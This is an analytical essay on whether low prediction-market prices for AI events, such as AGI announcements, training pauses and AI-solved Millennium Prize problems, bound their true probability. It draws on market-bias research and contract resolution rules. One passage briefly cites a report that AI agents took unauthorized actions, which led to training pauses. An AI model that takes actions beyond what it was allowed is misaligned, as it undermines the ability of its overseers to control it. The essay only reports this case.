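An observer could use the price c of a near-impossible contract to correct the price of an AI contract. If NO buyers set the price of both contracts, and both resolve on the same day on the same exchange, the formulas give q = (p − c)/(1 − c), so the observer doesn't have to guess r.

The 2026 Jesus contract and the OpenAI contract both resolve at the end of December. The Jesus contract cost about 2.5 cents early in the year. If it still cost that in June, the OpenAI contract at 13 cents implied a probability of 10.8%, close to the 11.0% at the bottom of the range for r at 4%. The same correction gives a contract at 3 cents a probability of half a percent.

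The Jesus contract is the weak point as a control, because a side bet may have raised its price. In February 2026 a second Polymarket contract opened on whether the Jesus contract would trade above 5 cents during a certain hour on February 17. According to InGame, people then bought YES on the original until it reached 4.7 cents on February 10, and the second contract drew over $665,000 in trades before settling at zero. Ted Frank, a lawyer quoted by Gizmodo, thought bettors were pushing up the original to profit from the second. Buying NO at 4.7 cents would have returned about 5.6% a year, but too few people did so to push the price back down at once.

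With c at 4.7 cents instead of 2.5, the estimate for the OpenAI contract drops from 10.8% to 8.7%, and the estimate for the 3-cent contract becomes negative. A control can therefore show that a 3-cent price may set no lower bound on the probability, but it is too noisy to convert 3 cents into an exact probability. A contract on something true by definition, which Neyman suggests, would be a better control because it would measure only how much traders want their cash.

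At the starting price of 2.5 cents a year ahead, NO buyers earned 2.6%, less than they could have earned from a broker. Money already in a Polymarket account earns nothing unless its owner bets it or qualifies for rewards, so even a small return is an improvement for some traders. For them r is below 4%, which lowers the floor.

### How much of the overpricing do fees and capital explain?

*Mechanisms, Efficiency and Probabilistic Accuracy of Scalable Prediction Markets* (Bergring, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that reviews the literature on Kalshi, argues that the longshot bias there comes from price steps and fees, not from mistakes in traders' judgment. If that were the full explanation, an observer could calculate the bias from the exchange's rules and subtract it.

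Fees are too small to explain the overpricing at 5 cents. Kalshi's fee at that price is 0.33 cents per contract, while the overpricing is 0.82 points. Even if NO buyers passed up every trade that the fee made unprofitable, more than half of the overpricing would remain.

Polymarket offers a cleaner test because it charged no fees for most of its history. According to its changelog, it introduced taker fees on 15-minute cryptocurrency contracts in January 2026, then extended them to a few sports and the other crypto contracts over the next two months, and to politics and technology on March 30. The data that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used end on March 29. Their returns also exclude fees, and they found longshot losses in markets with no reported fees. So fees can't be the main cause of the losses on Polymarket, although fees could add to the price of an AI contract there now.

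The same study also tested whether locked capital causes the overpricing. On some lists of rival outcomes, Polymarket lets traders share collateral, so money held against one bet also covers others. Suppose YES contracts on ten candidates cost 5 cents each. Buying NO on all ten costs $9.50, but only one candidate can win, so at least nine of the NO contracts will pay $1 each. With $9 guaranteed, the exchange has to hold only 50 cents. If the cost of locked capital caused the overpricing, buyers should lose much less on longshots in these lists than on other longshots. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the losses were no smaller.

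This is good evidence against a simple capital explanation, but the study compares different contracts, not the same contracts with and without shared collateral. Longshot buyers do especially badly on long lists of outcomes, losing 34% on average under the biggest headings. Whatever attracts people to very unlikely outcomes on a long list could hide the effect of a saving in capital.

Kalshi provides a second test because it began paying interest on positions on October 10, 2024. If locked capital were an important cause of the bias, cheap YES contracts should have become less overpriced afterward. But in Bürgi and colleagues' fitted lines, 5-cent YES contracts were about as overpriced in early 2025 as in 2024. The comparison is rough, since Kalshi was already paying interest in the last months of 2024, but it is consistent with the collateral result.

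Sometimes a price is too high by much more than the cost of capital can explain. Neyman recalls that in 2020, after Donald Trump had lost the election, traders still gave him about a 16% chance of becoming president. The inauguration was about ten weeks away, and with r at 4%, the floor for an impossible event ten weeks out is 0.8 cents.

These tests provide little evidence about contracts that last for years. Crypto accounts for 67% of the purchases in the Polymarket data, and some crypto contracts there run for only five minutes. Locking up a dollar for a day at 4% a year costs about a hundredth of a cent, so capital costs could not have caused overpricing in such contracts, and shared collateral could not have reduced it. Le found that longshots on Kalshi were more overpriced when resolution was over a month away than in the last hour. We would expect this from the no-trade range, but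 we would also expect it if people misjudge distant events more, or if enthusiasts have longer to buy. For a Polymarket contract on AI with ten years to run, the floor could be tens of cents, but too few contracts of that length have resolved to check this.

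## Enthusiastic buyers and the crowd's average belief

Skeptics who won't lock up 97 cents to gain 3 leave a high price alone, but someone still has to be willing to pay 3 cents for YES. The second premise of the ceiling reading is that these buyers are enthusiasts, people who are convinced the event will happen or who enjoy owning a claim on it. A few of them can set the price of a contract that nearly everyone else thinks is too expensive.

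### How a few buyers set a price

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out what a price reveals about traders' beliefs when those beliefs differ. In his model, traders care only about expected profit, are each too small to move the price, and have limited budgets unrelated to their beliefs. We can keep the arithmetic simple by assuming everyone has the same budget.

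Suppose 100 traders have $10 each and a YES contract costs 5 cents. Anyone who puts the chance above 5% spends all $10 on YES and gets 200 contracts. Anyone who puts it below 5% spends all $10 on NO at 95 cents and gets about 10.5. Every YES contract needs a matching NO contract, so the market balances only if 5 traders buy YES (1,000 contracts for $50) and 95 buy NO (1,000 contracts for $950).

If a share s of the traders buy YES at price p and the rest buy NO, then for each dollar of their total budget they want s/p YES contracts and (1−s)/(1−p) NO contracts. These amounts are equal, and the market clears, only when s = p. The price therefore equals the share of traders who think the event's probability is higher than the price.

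The price depends on the number of enthusiasts and hardly at all on how convinced they are. If 95 of 100 traders put the event's probability below 5%, the price is 5 cents whether the other five are certain it will happen or put it at 6%.

Part of this is bookkeeping, since the YES side of any trade at 5 cents puts up 5% of the money. Manski also assumes that everyone bets a full budget, so a share of the money can represent a share of the traders. If rich and poor traders hold different beliefs, the equation applies to dollars instead of traders. A price of 5 cents then means that people who think the price is too low own 5% of the money, and one person could own all of that 5%.

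### What the price says about the average

The same price is consistent with a wide range of average beliefs among traders. With 100 traders and a price of 5 cents, the average is highest if 95 of them put the probability just under 5% and the 5 enthusiasts are certain the event will happen. The average is then 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 100% = 9.75%, or (1−p)p + p = 2p − p² for a price p. It is lowest if the 95 think the event impossible and the 5 put the probability barely above 5%, which gives 0.05 × 5% = 0.25%, or p². Every average in between is also possible.

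| Price | Lowest average belief | Highest average belief |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 0.09% | 5.9% |
| 5 cents | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 13 cents | 1.7% | 24.3% |
| 40 cents | 16% | 64% |

When the price is low, the average belief of traders is therefore at most about twice the price. If a contract on an AI catastrophe costs 3 cents, its traders could on average put the probability at almost 6%. The price is still evidence that the average trader's estimate is below 10%, but it doesn't show that the average is 3% or less.

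At any price under 50 cents, more than half of the traders in Manski's model believe the chance is lower than the price. So such a price is always an upper bound on the median trader's belief, even when the average belief is higher.

When most skeptics' estimates are well below the price, the average can exceed the price only if the enthusiasts are very convinced. Suppose the 95 skeptics are spread evenly between 0 and 5%. The 5 enthusiasts would then have to average more than 52.5% for the group's average to exceed the 5% price. Opinions about AI catastrophe differ enough that this is conceivable, but it would be strange on most subjects.

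Milder disagreement has the opposite effect. If all 100 traders' beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 10%, the average is 5%, but the price settles at 9.1 cents because 9.1% of the traders hold beliefs above that level. If the average is accurate, the contract is overpriced by 4 points, even though no one holds an extreme view. Manski notes that the economist Mukhtar Ali derived the same equation for two-horse races in 1977 and offered it as an explanation of the favorite-longshot bias.

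Traders may also revise their beliefs after seeing the price, and Manski shows that the price can stay the same when they do. A trader who starts at 50%, sees a price of 5 cents and moves halfway toward it ends at 27.5%, so she still buys. If everyone moves halfway, the price stays at 5 cents, but the highest possible average belief falls from 9.75% to about 7.4%.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's paper "something of a red herring", because supporters of prediction markets claim only that prices predict events well, and a price can do that without equaling the crowd's average belief. This is a fair reply for elections and football, where thousands of resolved contracts support it. It is less helpful for AI catastrophe, which has no such record. The main reason to take that price seriously is the claim that it reflects what sensible people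 believe, and Manski's bounds apply directly to that claim.

### Traders who dislike risk

Manski's traders bet everything when they disagree even slightly with the price. *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (Gjerstad, 2004) and *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) instead model traders who dislike risk and bet more when they disagree more. Both papers prove that if traders have logarithmic utility, the price exactly equals the average belief, however beliefs are spread. A person with logarithmic utility dislikes losing half her money as much as she likes doubling it.

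Such a trader with budget y and belief q buys y(q−p)/(p(1−p)) YES contracts, or the equivalent number of NO contracts if the result is negative. Her bet is proportional to the gap between her belief and the price, so YES and NO purchases balance when the price equals the average belief. Suppose half the traders believe 8%, half believe 2%, and each has $1,000. At 5 cents, each trader in the first group buys 632 YES contracts for $32, and each trader in the second buys 632 NO contracts for $600.

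This example depends on the skeptics staking 60% of their money to profit from a disagreement of 3 points, which few people would do. If no skeptic will risk more than $100, the price rises to 7.3 cents, although the average belief is still 5%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz observe that people who bet against a longshot are more likely to run short of money than people who bet on it. This shortage, together with the cost of locking up capital, is the best theoretical reason to expect a low-priced contract to trade above the crowd's average belief.

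Also, the price exactly matches the average belief only under certain conditions. In *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, He and Treich prove that the match holds for every spread of beliefs only if traders have logarithmic utility. Mantovani and Filippin, who ran a laboratory experiment, add in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?* that it depends on the market's rules.

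With other attitudes to risk, the price can be above or below the average belief. Economists measure dislike of risk with a coefficient that is 0 for Manski's traders and 1 for logarithmic utility. Gjerstad shows that when beliefs are symmetric around an average below 50%, the price is above the average if the coefficient is between 0.5 and 1, and below it if the coefficient is greater than 1. Typical estimates run from 0.5 to 1.5, so we can't tell from them whether a cheap contract's price is above or below the average belief.

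The error is usually small. In Gjerstad's examples with the lower estimates, the price is within 0.8 cents of the average, but those examples only cover averages from 30% to 70%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz find gaps of up to about a point when beliefs span 10 points, with the largest gaps near 0 and 100. A one-point gap hardly matters at 50 cents, but it is a third of a 3-cent price.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also compared real-money prices with estimates from a free contest, where players estimated each football team's chance of winning. There were an average of 1,320 estimates per game. For teams that were unlikely to win, the price was lower than the players' average estimate, which counts against reading low prices as upper bounds. The comparison is imperfect because the contest players were not the people trading the contracts, and careless players may have overstated small chances.

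They warn that prices near zero may be less useful as forecasts when beliefs are very spread out, when something limits trading, or when traders are unusually fond of risk. A contract on an AI catastrophe could have all three problems.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2009), in *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs*, show that when traders with limited budgets start from different opinions, the price moves too little in response to new information. As the price rises, each enthusiast's money buys fewer contracts, so further buying has to come from people who are less convinced. In the example with beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 10%, if news triples everyone's estimate, the average rises from 5% to 15%, but the price rises only from 9.1 to 23.1 cents, about two and a half times as high. A price recorded soon after an alarming AI result is therefore a less reliable upper bound on the average belief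 than the same price in a quiet month.

### Who buys cheap contracts

If a fixed group of gamblers kept longshots expensive, an observer could check whether that group trades AI contracts. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for such a group on Polymarket. Each month they took accounts that had bought something in at least two of the previous six months and measured the share of their spending that went to contracts below 10 cents. After adjusting for trading volume, activity and subject, they picked out the 10% of accounts with the strongest taste for longshots.

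The taste for longshots lasts. This tenth made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases by value. Six months later, when the periods used to classify them no longer overlapped, 30.4% of those who could still be classified were in the top tenth again, about three times the share expected by chance.

But these accounts don't explain the losses. They lost 21.96% on the next month's longshots, while the others lost 20.33%. They also bore 22.6% of gross losses, less than their share of purchases. Inexperience doesn't explain the losses either. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe sorted accounts into five groups by experience, and all five lost money on longshots, from 21.55% in the most experienced group to 44.13% in the second least experienced.

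One possible explanation, which they mention but don't test, is that each contract attracts its own believers. This is close to Manski's model, where traders whose beliefs are above the price in one market may have beliefs below it in the next. If so, an observer can't tell whether an AI contract is overpriced by checking for known gamblers among its buyers, because fans of a technology can overpay for a YES contract on it without ever buying another longshot.

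Enthusiasts also seem to concentrate in heavily traded markets. In the quarter of the data with the most earlier trading, longshot buyers lost 28.72% per dollar, compared with 4% to 7% in the other three quarters. Most AI contracts draw little money, so this is only weak evidence that their buyers overpay as much as those in the top quarter.

Some people may buy longshots to resell them, without believing in them. When buyers posted an offer and waited for a seller, the contract's trading price was on average 4.85% higher five minutes after the purchase and 6.62% higher a day after, but the same purchases lost 36.27% if held to resolution. Buyers who planned to resell could have made a profit on paper, though the later trades may have been at sellers' asking prices, which the original buyers couldn't have gotten immediately.

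### The taste for YES

Overpaying for unlikely events is different from overpaying for YES. Someone who only liked long odds would overpay for a 5-cent NO contract as readily as for a 5-cent YES. Becker's Kalshi data suggest a preference for YES itself, since YES contracts did worse than NO contracts across the price range. Bartlett and O'Hara's finding that YES is too expensive on contracts about single companies and people also supports this.

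This evidence is the most relevant to AI, because the dramatic outcome is nearly always the YES side. In a contract on whether a company will announce AGI, a person excited by the idea buys YES. Neither study surveyed the buyers, so it is unclear why they pay extra for YES. They may enjoy backing an event, or they may misjudge how often a named event happens by a deadline.

Some traders say they profit, or even make a living, by betting against enthusiastic buyers. DL News' *How Vitalik Buterin made $70,000 on Polymarket* reports on a January 2026 interview with Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He looks for markets in "crazy mode" and bets that "crazy things won't happen". His examples were Donald Trump winning the Nobel Peace Prize and the collapse of the dollar. Inabinet, who summarized the interview for the crypto newsletter Bankless, adds that Buterin concentrates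 on politics and technology.

Buterin said he made the $70,000 in 2025 on about $440,000 of bets, a return of just under 16%. NO contracts bought at 86 cents would earn about that much if every one paid out. At 97 cents they would earn only about 3%, so he either bet against events whose YES contracts cost well over 3 cents or reused the same money several times in the year. His profit is therefore better evidence about YES contracts priced between 13 and 19 cents than about the cheapest ones.

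It is also one winner's account of one good year, and a strategy of this type can win steadily before a single large loss. Buterin is also an investor in the exchange, according to the title of The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'* (2026). People who buy longshots are sometimes better informed. DL News mentions Buterin alongside the trader known as Domer, who made $100,000 by betting that Robert Francis Prevost would become pope when the market put his chances at 5%.

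### Forty cents on a training pause

On October 10, 2026, Polymarket posted on X that Anthropic had a 40% chance of pausing AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) described the scenario as "considered fringe just months ago" and told investors that the figure was too high to ignore.

A contract at 40 cents is a useful case, even though it isn't a longshot, because the usual obstacles to selling were nearly absent. A skeptic could buy NO for about 60 cents and, if there was no pause, collect a dollar three weeks later, a gain of 67%. Even someone who put the chance of a pause at 20% could expect to turn 60 cents into 80. Locked capital and fees can't explain why such a person would stay out. If 40 cents was far too high, it was because few skeptics were watching or they had little money to bet.

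Buyers also had an ordinary reason to expect a pause. International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reported on September 1 that Anthropic was pausing some training and evaluations, and that OpenAI had paused work in August. Since something like the event had already happened, a buyer did not need to be very enthusiastic to think it could happen again. The contract's definition of a pause would have mattered a great deal, but 24/7 Wall St. did not give the rules. It wrote of Anthropic halting training, which is a much bigger step than pausing some of it.

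The article came out three weeks before the deadline, so it couldn't report how the bet ended, and the result alone would not show whether buyers had overpaid. Suppose a skeptic put the chance of a pause at 20% while the market put it at 40%. If no pause came, the result would favor the skeptic by only 4 to 3, because the skeptic had given that outcome 80% and the market 60%. If a pause came, it would favor the market by 2 to 1. Detecting a bias would take many such contracts. The closest thing to a track record is Bartlett and O'Hara's finding that single-name YES contracts priced in the forties paid out 37% of the time, which would lower a price of 40 cents by only a few cents.

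Manski's bounds are also wide at this price, from 16% to 64%, so the price doesn't show what traders believed on average about a pause.

### Buyers on the other side

Enthusiastic YES buyers make a price an upper bound only if other traders don't offset them, and several groups could. Some accounts habitually buy expensive contracts, which include NO on unlikely events. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the 10% of accounts with the strongest preference for contracts priced at 90 cents or more made 15.1% of the next month's purchases in that range. Those accounts earned 0.25%, while other buyers earned 0.88%.

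Buyers of NO who settle for an average gain of 0.25% will push a longshot's price down much further than a careful investor would. At a NO price of 97 cents, that gain corresponds to a YES probability of about 2.8%, almost the full 3-cent price, so these buyers could remove most of the overpricing. They still made a small profit on average, so there is no sign that they push longshots below their true chances, but that figure covers markets on every subject, not just AI.

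Skeptics of AI are a second group. Their presence doesn't bias a market, but if they are overrepresented, the price reflects their beliefs and not those of the wider public. Suppose that 10 people in 100 put the chance of some AI disaster at 30% and the other 90 put it at 1%. If all of them traded with equal budgets, Manski's equation would give a price of 10 cents. If 7 of the 10 worried people never open an account, only 3 of the 93 traders hold beliefs above the price, and it falls to 3.2 cents. The price is still an upper bound on the traders' average belief, which is 1.9%, but not on the average for all 100 people, which is 3.9%.

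Employees of AI companies are the third group. An employee who knows that an event priced at 3 cents is about to happen could multiply her money 33 times by buying YES, while one who knows it won't happen can earn only 3% by buying NO. If company policy or exchange rules keep both from trading, the price loses much more upward pressure than downward pressure, so a low price is a less reliable upper bound.

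Bans on insider trading don't always work. In January 2026 Fortune reported that an anonymous Polymarket trader had made more than $400,000 betting on the downfall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that officials in Washington wanted answers. If AI employees trade despite such bans, a price that stays at 3 cents as the deadline approaches is evidence that they don't expect the event. Outsiders can seldom tell whether those employees are trading.

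### What an observer can check

The gap between the bid and the ask is easy to look up and can be wide. When Polymarket displayed 7% for an Anthropic valuation of $2.00 to $2.25 trillion, YES cost 11.1 cents and the best bid was 3.2 cents. An enthusiast who thought the chance was 10% had no reason to buy at 11.1 cents, so the displayed 7% did not rule out that belief.

Open interest, the number of contracts that currently exist, shows how much money is committed at a given price. Trading volume is a poor substitute because a contract that changes hands ten times adds ten to the volume and nothing to the open interest. If 50,000 contracts exist at 3 cents, the YES contracts are worth $1,500 in total. One enthusiast could easily supply that, while NO buyers have to tie up $48,500.

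It also helps to know who holds the contracts. Polymarket's public trading records link each trade to an account, so anyone can see whether one account owns most of the YES side. If one does, the price depends heavily on how much that person is willing to pay, and it is a mistake to read it as the crowd's view. Likewise, if one account dominates the NO side, the price may be lower than the crowd's average belief. One person can have several accounts, so ownership may be more concentrated than it appears in the records.

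Finally, an observer can check how the price responded to important news. Astral Codex Ten describes the days after the US government labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Polymarket's contract on the company reaching a valuation of $500 billion fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. A separate instrument tracking the company's value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and returned to $550 billion within a day or two. Two markets moving together on the same news is a good sign that informed people were trading in both. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the first move is too small and later moves continue in the same direction, so the price a few days after the news is more informative than the price an hour after it. If a 3-cent contract on AI doesn't move at all after a major result, its traders may have judged the news irrelevant, or nobody may have been paying attention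 to the market.

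## What the contract says and what the reader wants to know

The fourth premise of the ceiling reading is that the contract event is the one the reader wants to know about. If it isn't, even a price that exactly matched the chance of a payout could mislead, and the error can be far larger than the point or so that correcting for longshot bias takes off a 5-cent price.

### From the contract event to the target event

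Call the target event E. A contract can pay because E happened, or it can pay although E didn't happen. Let h be the chance of a YES resolution if E happens, and f the chance of a YES resolution if it doesn't. If the price p equals the total chance of a payout, then

p = P(E) × h + (1 − P(E)) × f

and solving for the probability of E gives

P(E) = (p − f) / (h − f).

Suppose a contract costs 3 cents and its rules are so strict that it would pay in only one in five cases where E happens, and never otherwise. Then h is 0.2, f is 0, and P(E) is 3%/0.2, or 15%, which is five times the price.

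Now suppose the contract also has a 2% chance of paying if E doesn't happen. P(E) falls to 0.01/0.18, about 5.6%. Almost two thirds of the 3-cent price comes from the chance of a payout without E.

The price is an upper bound on P(E) exactly when a payout without E is at least as likely as E without a payout. If h is the chance of a payout when E happens and f is the chance of a payout when it doesn't, this means f must be at least p(1 − h)/(1 − p), where p is the price. At 3 cents, f must be at least about 2.5% if h is 0.2, but only about 0.3% if h is 0.9.

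Dividing by a small number also magnifies mistakes. With h at 0.2 and f at 0, a price that is one point too high makes P(E) five points too high. If the price is 3% but the chance of a payout is really 2%, P(E) is 10%, not 15%. An observer should therefore correct the price for bias and fees before using the formula.

### A proof that doesn't pay

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. Grigori Perelman solved one, and the other six remained open in early 2026. Kalshi sells contracts that pay if the institute officially announces an award for any of the six by a given date. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* listed the prices below in June 2026. The last column follows from the institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which allows a prize only if at least two years have passed since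 a suitable refereed journal published the solution.

| Award announced before | Price | Latest publication date for the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3 cents | end of 2024 |
| 2028 | 13 cents | end of 2025 |
| 2029 | 33 cents | end of 2026 |
| 2030 | 38 cents | end of 2027 |
| 2035 | 58 cents | end of 2032 |

As of June 2026, a solution found that year could not win an award before 2027 or 2028 unless the institute used its power to change its rules. For the 3-cent contract, h was close to zero, and we can't learn anything about an event from a contract's price when the event hardly affects the payout. The cost of locking up money until December accounts for as much as 2 of the 3 cents, at least for traders who earn no interest.

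That September, AI solved one of the six. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and the prize process as "deliberately unhurried". A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities around the proof checker Lean verified it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, called this a moment of "enormous historic significance" but announced no award.

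A mathematical breakthrough did happen in 2026, but the 3-cent contract pays only if there is an award, so people who bought it to bet on a breakthrough will lose their money unless the award comes in the last weeks of December. The price was probably too high for the event defined in the rules, but people who cited 3 cents as an upper bound on the chance of a breakthrough were still wrong.

The "before 2028" contract shows the same problem at a higher price. Nobody had published an accepted solution by the end of 2025, so 13 cents looks too high given the institute's two-year wait. A skeptic who bought NO at about 87 cents stood to earn nearly 10% a year, plus any interest from Kalshi. Either traders expected the institute to waive the wait, or few of them had read its rules. Even if the first three premises of the ceiling reading were true of this contract, its price would not give an upper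 bound on the probability of a solution.

The wait is one of several obstacles. Mathematicians must also generally accept the solution, and then a committee of at least three people must review it, if the institute thinks it deserves one. The institute can decide to give no prize if it can't settle who deserves the credit, which is an open question when AI agents did the work. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on Navier-Stokes for 88 hours, and the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as subject experts. OpenAI said it would not seek the prize. That may not matter in itself, since the institute accepts no submissions, but the two-year wait can't begin until a journal publishes the solution.

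Kalshi's wording adds another obstacle, because its rules call for "a positive proof as originally stated, not a counterexample or disproof". OpenAI's result is that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations can "blow up", which many people would call a disproof of the claim that they always behave well. The institute accepts an answer in either direction for this problem, so a YES holder could argue that proving a blow-up is a positive proof of one of the permitted answers. Kalshi could still resolve the contract to NO, even if the institute paid its million dollars.

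An observer can estimate h by multiplying the chances of getting past each obstacle. Take the "before 2030" contract and a solution found in 2026. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a journal publishes it by the end of 2027, a 50% chance that acceptance and the committee's work then finish in time, a 70% chance that the institute decides on an award, and an 80% chance that Kalshi counts it. Then h is just under 0.2.

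These figures are guesses, but if f is zero, h can't be lower than the price, because P(E) can't exceed 100%. At 38 cents, an h of 0.2 would imply a P(E) of 190%. Either the guesses are too low, perhaps because several solved problems would give several chances of an award, or the contract is overpriced.

Other contracts about the same six problems have a much higher h. Polymarket's 2025 edition, recorded in Struct's *will a millennium prize problem be solved before the end of 2025*, would have paid if the institute announced an award "or otherwise that any one of these problems has been solved". Under that wording, traders in 2026 would have argued over the word "apparently". On the play-money site Manifold, *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* requires a peer-reviewed paper, general acceptance and credit to the AI as the main solver, but not recognition from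 the institute. It stood at 35% in July 2025. The later deadline accounts for some of the difference from Kalshi's 3 cents, but a reader who looked only at Kalshi's nearest contract would not have known that a broader question was trading at more than ten times the price.

### An announcement that pays whether or not it is true

Contracts on a company announcing AGI have the opposite problem. Their f is well above zero, because the announcement need not be true. According to Solflare, Kalshi's version of the OpenAI contract resolves yes if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, with the outcome "verified from OpenAI", so the only source for the resolution is the company whose claim is in doubt.

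Let E be some company building AGI before 2027, and take Kalshi's April price of 15 cents for OpenAI announcing AGI by then. Suppose h, the chance of that announcement if E happens, is 0.5, since another company could get there first or OpenAI could avoid the word. If f, the chance of an announcement without AGI, is 5%, then P(E) is 22%. If f is 10%, P(E) is 12.5%, and if f is 14%, P(E) is less than 3%. The price is an upper bound on P(E) only if f is above about 9%. Two people who agree on the price and on h can therefore differ by a factor of eight on P(E) because they trust company statements to different degrees.

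They may also mean different things by AGI. Someone with a strict definition will think an announcement without AGI is fairly likely, and so set f high and P(E) low. Someone with a loose definition might agree with Greg Brockman that OpenAI had already reached AGI in September. The formula works with either definition, as long as the same one is used throughout.

Kalshi's prices of 15 cents for before 2027, 26 for before 2028 and 44 for before 2030 show when traders expected the announcement. The first price implies an 85% chance that OpenAI makes none in 2026. In that case, the extra 11 cents for 2027 implies a 13% chance in that year, and the extra 18 cents for 2028 and 2029 also works out at 13% a year. A steady rate like this would fit an announcement that a company can make whenever it likes better than a technology that traders expected to get closer every year. Three prices from a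 thin market aren't enough to tell which of these traders had in mind.

A ladder allows one check that doesn't depend on anyone's definitions. An announcement before 2027 is also an announcement before 2030, so a contract with a later deadline should never cost less than one with an earlier deadline. If it does, a trader can buy YES on the later contract and NO on the earlier one for less than a dollar in total, and the pair will pay at least a dollar. A ladder that breaks this rule for long has too few traders for any of its prices to be very informative.

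### Who decides, and what happens when traders disagree

h and f depend partly on who makes the ruling, either Kalshi's staff or Polymarket's UMA voters, whose votes are weighted by the coins they hold. The voters can rule NO on an event that happened. *Polymarket Resolves Strategy Bitcoin Bet as No* (Kim, 2026) describes a contract on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31, 2026. Strategy's filing showed that it sold 32 bitcoin, worth about $2.5 million, between May 26 and May 31. But the proof came out only after the deadline, and the contract settled as NO on June 4.

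The resolution would have misled a reader about whether Strategy sold bitcoin. AI contracts can have the same problem. If a laboratory reached a result in late December and published it in January, YES holders might get nothing.

Voters can also err in the other direction, which raises f. Astral Codex Ten describes a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. The two countries seemed to agree in February, but the agreement fell apart. In March, when few voters were paying attention, a group of YES holders pushed for a payout based on the February agreement, and the final vote was 99% for YES. A contract can also pay out wrongly because its source is wrong. One that depended on a research institute's map of the war in Ukraine paid YES on the capture of a town after someone made a false edit to the map a few hours before resolution.

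Markets with large sums at stake can still end in disputes over how they should resolve. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that 99% of the voting power had backed YES by June 17, while critics called the deal an interim measure. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem* adds that concentrated voting power lets a small group of participants influence the outcome. Traders can keep trading during a dispute, so the price at that stage is a forecast of how the voters will read the rules. News about the event then moves the price only if it might sway the voters.

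Bad rulings are rare overall. Astral Codex Ten points out that Polymarket resolves about a thousand contracts a month and Kalshi closer to five thousand, and that only a few go wrong. If 3 in every 1,000 contracts paid without their event, the probability implied by a 3-cent price with h at 1 would fall only slightly, to 2.7%. For a contract at a third of a cent, such payouts could account for nearly the whole price. AI contracts are probably disputed more often than average, because most contracts are about things like final scores, which people rarely disagree about.

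### Narrow contracts and broad events

An observer doesn't always need h and f. If one event can't happen without another, it can't be more probable than the other. The Clay institute can't award a prize for a solution that doesn't exist, so a solution is at least as probable as an award. The price of the narrow contract is then a lower bound on the probability of the broad event, never an upper bound.

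In June 2026, Kalshi's price of 58 cents for an award before 2035 was therefore evidence of at least a 58% chance that someone would solve one of the six problems by then. The 3-cent price for an award before 2027 also gave a lower bound of 3%, but it wasn't useful because nobody would have disputed it.

A price gives this kind of lower bound only if the contract isn't overpriced. Longshot bias tends to make unlikely outcomes overpriced, so it supports treating a low price as an upper bound but makes the same price less reliable as a lower bound. If the institute's rules made an award before 2028 nearly impossible, the contract's 13-cent price was not a safe lower bound on the probability of anything.

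The price of an event is an upper bound on the chance of any narrower event it contains. Kalshi's price of 44 cents for OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 is therefore an upper bound on the chance that it does so before 2029, a date for which Solflare lists no price. It isn't an upper bound on the chance that any company announces AGI before 2030, which is a broader event. A company could also build AGI without announcing it, or announce it without building it, so the price of an announcement is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the chance that AGI is built, and the observer still has to estimate h and f.

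Adding the prices of several narrow contracts can sometimes give an upper bound on the probability of a broader event. Suppose contracts on an AGI announcement this year cost 13 cents for OpenAI, 6 for Google and 4 for Anthropic. If none of the contracts is underpriced, the chance that at least one of the three companies makes the announcement is at most 23%, and it is lower if two of them might both do so this year. This bound excludes announcements by other developers, such as Meta or a Chinese laboratory.

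## Contracts that may not pay when the catastrophe happens

The third premise of treating a low price as an upper bound is that nothing pushes the price of an AI contract below the probability of the event. This premise fails if people are reluctant to hold a contract that pays only after a disaster. How far their reluctance lowers the price depends on what they expect a dollar to be worth then.

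### What a dollar is worth after the event

Let the value ratio, m, be how much a dollar is worth to its holder if the event happens, divided by how much it is worth if the event doesn't. Suppose a trader thinks the event has probability q and would otherwise keep her money, without earning interest, until the contract resolves.

A YES contract gives her a dollar worth m with probability q, so it is worth qm to her. The p dollars she pays for it would be worth m each if the event happened and 1 each if it didn't, so keeping them is worth p(qm + 1 − q). The two are equal at the fair price:

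p = qm / (qm + 1 − q)

An observer who knows the price and wants the probability can turn this around:

q = p / (p + m(1 − p))

The odds implied by the price equal m times the odds of the event. The table applies the formula to a 3-cent contract and a 13-cent contract.

| Value ratio m | Probability behind a 3-cent price | Probability behind a 13-cent price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 7.0% |
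| 1 | 3.0% | 13.0% |
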